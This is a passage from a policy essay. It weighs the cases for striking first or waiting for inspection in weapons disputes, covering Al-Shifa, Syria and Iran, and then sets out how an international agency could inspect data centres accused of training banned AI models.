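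Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site is guilty. If it waits, inspectors would clear an innocent site 80% of the time, while a real programme would escape 10% of the time. Waiting then has a 24% chance of preventing a mistaken attack (0.3 × 0.8) and a 7% chance of losing a real programme (0.7 × 0.1). The government should wait unless an escape would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as bombing an innocent site. At 95% certainty, the chances are 4% and 9.5%. Waiting then makes sense only if a mistaken attack would be at least 2.4 times as bad as an escape. Overconfidence therefore makes a mistaken attack more likely and also makes the inspection that would prevent it look unnecessary.

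Al-Shifa gives little support to the case for haste. The US government feared another attack by bin Laden, but the factory could not be moved, and by Rouhi's dates officials had the laboratory result a month before the strike. They could have used that month to look for a second sample or find out who owned the plant. Some evidence remained even after the strike, because the septic tank survived, and the main obstacle to an inquiry was the US government's refusal to have one.

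Syria is the best case for striking first. The reactor was real, and Syria had hidden it from inspectors and obstructed the IAEA for years after the attack. Bombing it after it started up would also have risked spreading radioactive material. Still, Israel had shown the Americans photographs from inside the building in the spring of 2007, and neither government told the IAEA in the months before the attack. A question from the agency would have warned Syria, which might have refused a visit, as North Korea had in 1993. But Syria could not have moved the reactor, and a refusal would have strengthened the public case for attacking it.

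Tonnes of the programme's reactor fuel also stayed hidden in Syria after the bombing and through a long civil war, and inspectors could find it only after the government changed. They could still confirm the reactor after 19 years because uranium particles and buried cooling pipes last that long. The servers at Sharif University are unlikely to provide comparable evidence in 2045.

In Iran there is evidence for both arguments. The strikes of 2025 lengthened the time Iran needed to enrich uranium for a bomb from about a week to several months, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites. People who favoured the attacks can reasonably count that as a success. But the enriched uranium was the easiest part of the programme to move, because a few lorries could carry it. Inspectors had verified nearly all of it before the attack, and since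 then they have been unable to check whether it is still there. As Libnanews points out, this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. But if a government now claims that Iran is secretly making a bomb from that uranium, the IAEA can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

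## What an inspection body for AI would need

The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium despite having decades of records and a legal right to inspect. An inspection body for AI would start with neither. Several institutions already study, test or regulate AI, but none could accept a government's secret evidence about a foreign data centre and send inspectors to check it.

### What exists now

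The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise existing research in a yearly report. They can't demand data from a company or a state, and their mandate leaves out military AI.

The international network of national AI institutes, which began in 2024, has more practical skill. Members such as Britain's AI Security Institute test powerful models for dangerous abilities, and sometimes run joint tests to compare their methods. But they rely mostly on developers for access, and China was not a founding member.

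The European Commission comes closest to being an inspector. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, test the models itself, ask for access to the source code and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Since August 2026 it has had the power to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a government accused a European company of building a system solely for an army, and the accusation were true, the Commission would have no authority over that system.

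The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text says "AI". Neither passage explains what counts as an incident or what the two governments would have to tell each other.

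The United States and China have made some progress since. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing models before release, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Their direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes (*U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). A week later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Nobody has explained how one country would check that a person in the other had approved an attack. In its account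 of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

An incident channel is very different from an inspection because each government decides what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Both governments would have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. A government could still use the channel to ask about a suspicious project before accusing anyone in public.

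Inspections would be much harder to agree on. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks between the United States and China in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments did agree later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

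### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed public design for an AI inspectorate is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They concede that there is currently no political will for the agreement. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it, and a technical body would do the daily work.

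| Question | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| Who receives intelligence? | The technical body, which passes everything on to the United States and China |
| Who can request an inspection? | Any member, but the United States and China must both approve |
| What evidence does an inspection require? | "Credible information" |
| Does the accused get a hearing? | Members have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain; non-members have no such right |
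| When may a member use force? | As a last resort, on "credible evidence" of prohibited work |
| What must the attacker publish? | Its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping |
| Who reviews the attack? | The Executive Council |

The draft bans training above a fixed amount of computing and requires members to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It assumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore have to prove only how much computing someone did, which is far easier than proving why they did it. Nuclear safeguards work in a similar way, since a state that hides uranium breaks its agreement whatever the uranium was for.

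The draft's rules on surprise inspections are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but are weaker. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the draft, an inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries with the most advanced AI would be the hardest to inspect by surprise, though they would still have to accept routine monitoring. Scher points out that no state has ever used the Convention's procedure, so even that may not work in practice.

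The standard for using force is also too close to the standard for an inspection. "Credible information" and "credible evidence" sound almost the same, and the draft defines neither. It lists steps that should normally come before an attack, including sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An inspection isn't on the list, although the draft's notes express the hope that members would wait for a ruling. The attacker would have to identify the activities and assets it had targeted, which nobody did after the bombing of Sharif University, but it wouldn't have to publish any evidence. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

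Countries that never joined would be worst off, because members could attack them without giving them a hearing. The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack, and an agreement among members can't remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter.

### Everything goes to Washington and Beijing

The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. This is sensible because the two governments are unlikely to rely on an international staff that knows more than their own analysts, and the draft expects each of them to run its own verification effort.

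But governments would then have little reason to report anything about either country. If Japan reported a secret Chinese data centre, the technical body would have to pass the report to China. In the earlier example of an intercepted message, showing it only to inspectors had a net value of +12, because the chance of losing the source was 10%. If the accused government also received the message, that chance might rise to 70%, the same as for publication, and the net value would fall to −36. A government could request an inspection without sharing its best evidence, but the inspectors would then know less about where to look.

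The rule also seems to conflict with an earlier paragraph of the same article, which requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities. A Chinese engineer thinking of reporting a secret Chinese project would want to know which paragraph prevails.

Other countries would have reason to worry about the United States in particular. In the 1990s it used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own eavesdropping, and the inspectors lost much of their credibility when newspapers revealed this in 1999. Inspectors' files on AI would contain companies' training methods and the location of every large data centre, which would help a government that wanted to steal the methods or sabotage the data centres. A better rule would give both governments the inspectors' own findings but let whoever supplied a tip decide who sees it. Intelligence agencies already share secrets on that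 condition, according to the draft's notes.

### From watching chips to questioning people

Research on verification has come to rely somewhat less on machines and more on people. In a 2025 paper on verifying AI agreements, Baker, Kulp and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of checks for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Anyone breaking an agreement would have to evade all six: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblowing.

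Scher's 2026 paper deals with bans on research, which may need only a few chips. It lists 28 possible methods, many borrowed from police work and company compliance. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Auditors could work full time inside an AI company, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that they know of no prohibited work. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only violations, so that inspectors never saw the rest.

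Scher's list is broader than the 2025 design but less developed. He ranks the methods informally and warns that some aren't ready to use. An AI reviewer, for example, is useful only if inspectors can be sure it was given the right code and wasn't tricked. If AI systems take over much of the research, inspectors will learn less from interviews, but they could monitor those systems far more closely than any human would tolerate.

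In a dispute over purpose, inspectors would need both approaches: devices to reveal undeclared training, and people or documents to show who wanted it.

### An accusation, worked through

Suppose a treaty bans training AI models to break into other countries' computer networks, and a new agency enforces it. (The superintelligence draft might not ban such a model, because it limits the scale of training and certain kinds of research, not cyberweapons.) A member government tells the agency that a commercial data centre in another member state is training a banned model for that state's army. The company running the data centre has declared it civilian.

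The accuser brings a confidential file containing a former employee's statement and an intercepted message in which an army officer asks the company for a progress report. A few agency staff read the file in a secure room. They should ask how many other reports the accuser holds, including any that contradict the accusation, and whether the statement and the message could come from the same source. The accuser may refuse to answer, but the staff should then give the file less weight.

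If the agency asks the accused state for an explanation, it risks losing the evidence. A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a copy abroad in about seven minutes, and deleting the original would be even quicker. The superintelligence draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Those searches would have been useful at a uranium workshop, but they would achieve little at an AI site unless the agency was also monitoring its network connections.

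The best protection has to be in place before anyone makes an accusation. Every operator of a declared data centre could regularly send the agency fingerprints of its logs and saved models. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but any change to the file produces a different code. If the operator later can't produce a matching file, the inspectors know that it has lost or altered something, although they can't tell what. An operator could still leave secret work out of its logs, but then its chips would have used more electricity than the logs explain.

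Once it has the fingerprints, the agency can ask the company to account for all its training over three months, a period long enough to hide which week the intercept came from. The company answers that it built a model to find weaknesses in software so that the owners can fix them, and that the army is a customer because it has its own networks to protect. This is perfectly plausible. The agency keeps the case confidential for now, because an accusation alone can drive away a company's customers, as WuXi AppTec found.

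Inspectors then visit under managed access, meaning they work within limits agreed beforehand and see only what they need to answer their question. They pick a few stretches of training at random and have the company repeat them on site. If the results match the saved models, the logs for those stretches are probably accurate. Inspectors check the chips against serial numbers and sales records, and leave all storage devices behind. They also interview engineers. Scher suggests that an engineer's home state might oversee these interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would accuse their own army in front of a government official. Engineers would also need a way to contact the agency privately afterwards.

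Secrecy is most likely to stop an inspection when the inspectors want to test the model. The company doesn't want foreigners near an expensive model, and the inspectors want to keep their tests secret because they may include software flaws that nobody has fixed. Both sides could examine an isolated computer, load the model and the tests onto it, and release only the scores. But hostile states may never agree that a computer is safe, and if the company refuses the test, the inspectors have to rely on logs and interviews.

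If the model breaks into most of the practice networks during the test, this proves that it is capable of attacks, but not that anyone built it for them. The Los Angeles Times reported that people across the AI industry and government saw Mythos, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic, as having the abilities of an unprecedented cyberweapon. To establish purpose, inspectors would look for training material that a defender wouldn't need, such as the layout of a foreign electricity company's network, or for a contract that requires the model to hide its traces. A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring a licence for any model that scores above a certain level, whatever its purpose. Inspectors could enforce that more easily, but honest security companies would need licences too.

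The agency can report that it confirmed the accusation, refuted it, or couldn't decide. An undecided result can mean two very different things, as some invented figures show. In these figures, the accusation was 50% likely to be true before the inspection.

| Finding | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 45% | 1% | 98% |
| Refuted | 10% | 64% | 14% |
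| Undetermined, with full access | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Undetermined, with records missing | 25% | 5% | 83% |

An inconclusive inspection makes the accusation slightly less likely to be true if the company opened everything, but much more likely if the company lost files the agency had asked for. An agency that reported both results as "undetermined" would leave out most of what it had learned. Even a probability of 83% is not proof, because honest companies also lose files.

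The public summary should therefore state what the agency was looking for, what access it had, what it found and what it couldn't test. It should leave out the informant, the training method and the software flaws. The accused state can receive the full file, except for anything that would identify the accuser's sources.

Governments then decide what to do, as they do on the IAEA's Board. If the inspectors confirmed the accusation, the members could require the company to destroy the model under supervision and accept permanent monitors, and could impose sanctions if it refused. Bombing the data centre would destroy the chips but not a copy of the model on a disk in another city, and the army could continue the work there. The superintelligence draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. By its figures, a cluster of that size could do as much computing in about a week as a training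 run may use before it needs approval. That could be enough to adapt an existing model to a new task.

If the inspectors refute the accusation, the agency should publicise that finding as prominently as the accuser publicised the accusation. It should also keep a public count of how many tips each government has supplied and how many turned out to be right. Hans Blix had such a record for Iraq in early 2003, and it was better evidence of how reliable American and British intelligence was than anything in Powell's speech. If the result is undetermined, members could agree to six months of closer monitoring and a second visit, but they shouldn't treat it as permission to attack.

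### How much should an accuser disclose?

The agency in this example publishes a summary and keeps the file confidential. Other rules could require governments to publish all their evidence whenever they act, or allow them to act first in an emergency and submit their evidence for review afterwards.

Full publication would let anyone look for mistakes, and outsiders could have caught the errors in the Niger documents as easily as the IAEA did. But it would expose informants, and in an AI case it could also show other countries how to build the weapon. Supporters could propose publishing the evidence after a delay, perhaps five years, when the informant has left and the software flaws have been fixed. Delayed publication is a good addition to any rule because officials who know their files will become public have a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help a parliament that has to vote on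 a war next week. Governments should immediately publish only what reveals neither sources nor how to build the weapon, such as commercial satellite images.

If an agency publishes a summary and keeps the full file confidential, the public has to trust a small group of experts whose evidence it can't see. After the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW reduced this problem by sending its full report to every member state, but an AI agency could hardly send the details of a working cyberweapon to more than 190 governments. It could instead show the file to a few experts who are likely to disagree, drawn from the accused state, its allies and the accuser's allies, and let each of them publish a dissent. If a scientist from an ally of the accused state signs a finding against that state, the public has good reason to believe the finding without seeing the file. Some experts would probably vote as their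 governments told them to, but even then the public would learn which facts both sides accept.

Review after urgent action suits cases in which waiting for inspectors would be dangerous. But every attacker will say its case was urgent, and the building and its servers will be gone by the time anyone reviews the evidence. A sealed deposit would help. A government would give the agency an encrypted copy of its evidence before attacking, and the key afterwards. This takes minutes, doesn't warn the target, and prevents officials from assembling a better case once they know what they hit. The Pentagon's late report on WuXi AppTec showed that the date matters.

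The review would also need judges other than the attacker, which the superintelligence draft doesn't guarantee. A review also can't easily deal with a government that never admits to the attack. After the strike on Sharif University, Iran could have asked an agency to open a review, and the agency could have asked the United States and Israel whether either was responsible. If both had refused to answer, the agency could have reported only their refusal.

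Of the three options, a public summary with a confidential file is the best normal rule, with review afterwards as a narrow exception. The exception needs a strict definition of urgency, because people who fear superintelligence tend to think that every case is urgent. Under the draft, members need not try other measures first in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could cover almost anything in AI. A stricter rule would require the attacker to show what would have happened before inspectors could arrive. Few governments could meet that requirement if inspectors can arrive within 24 hours.
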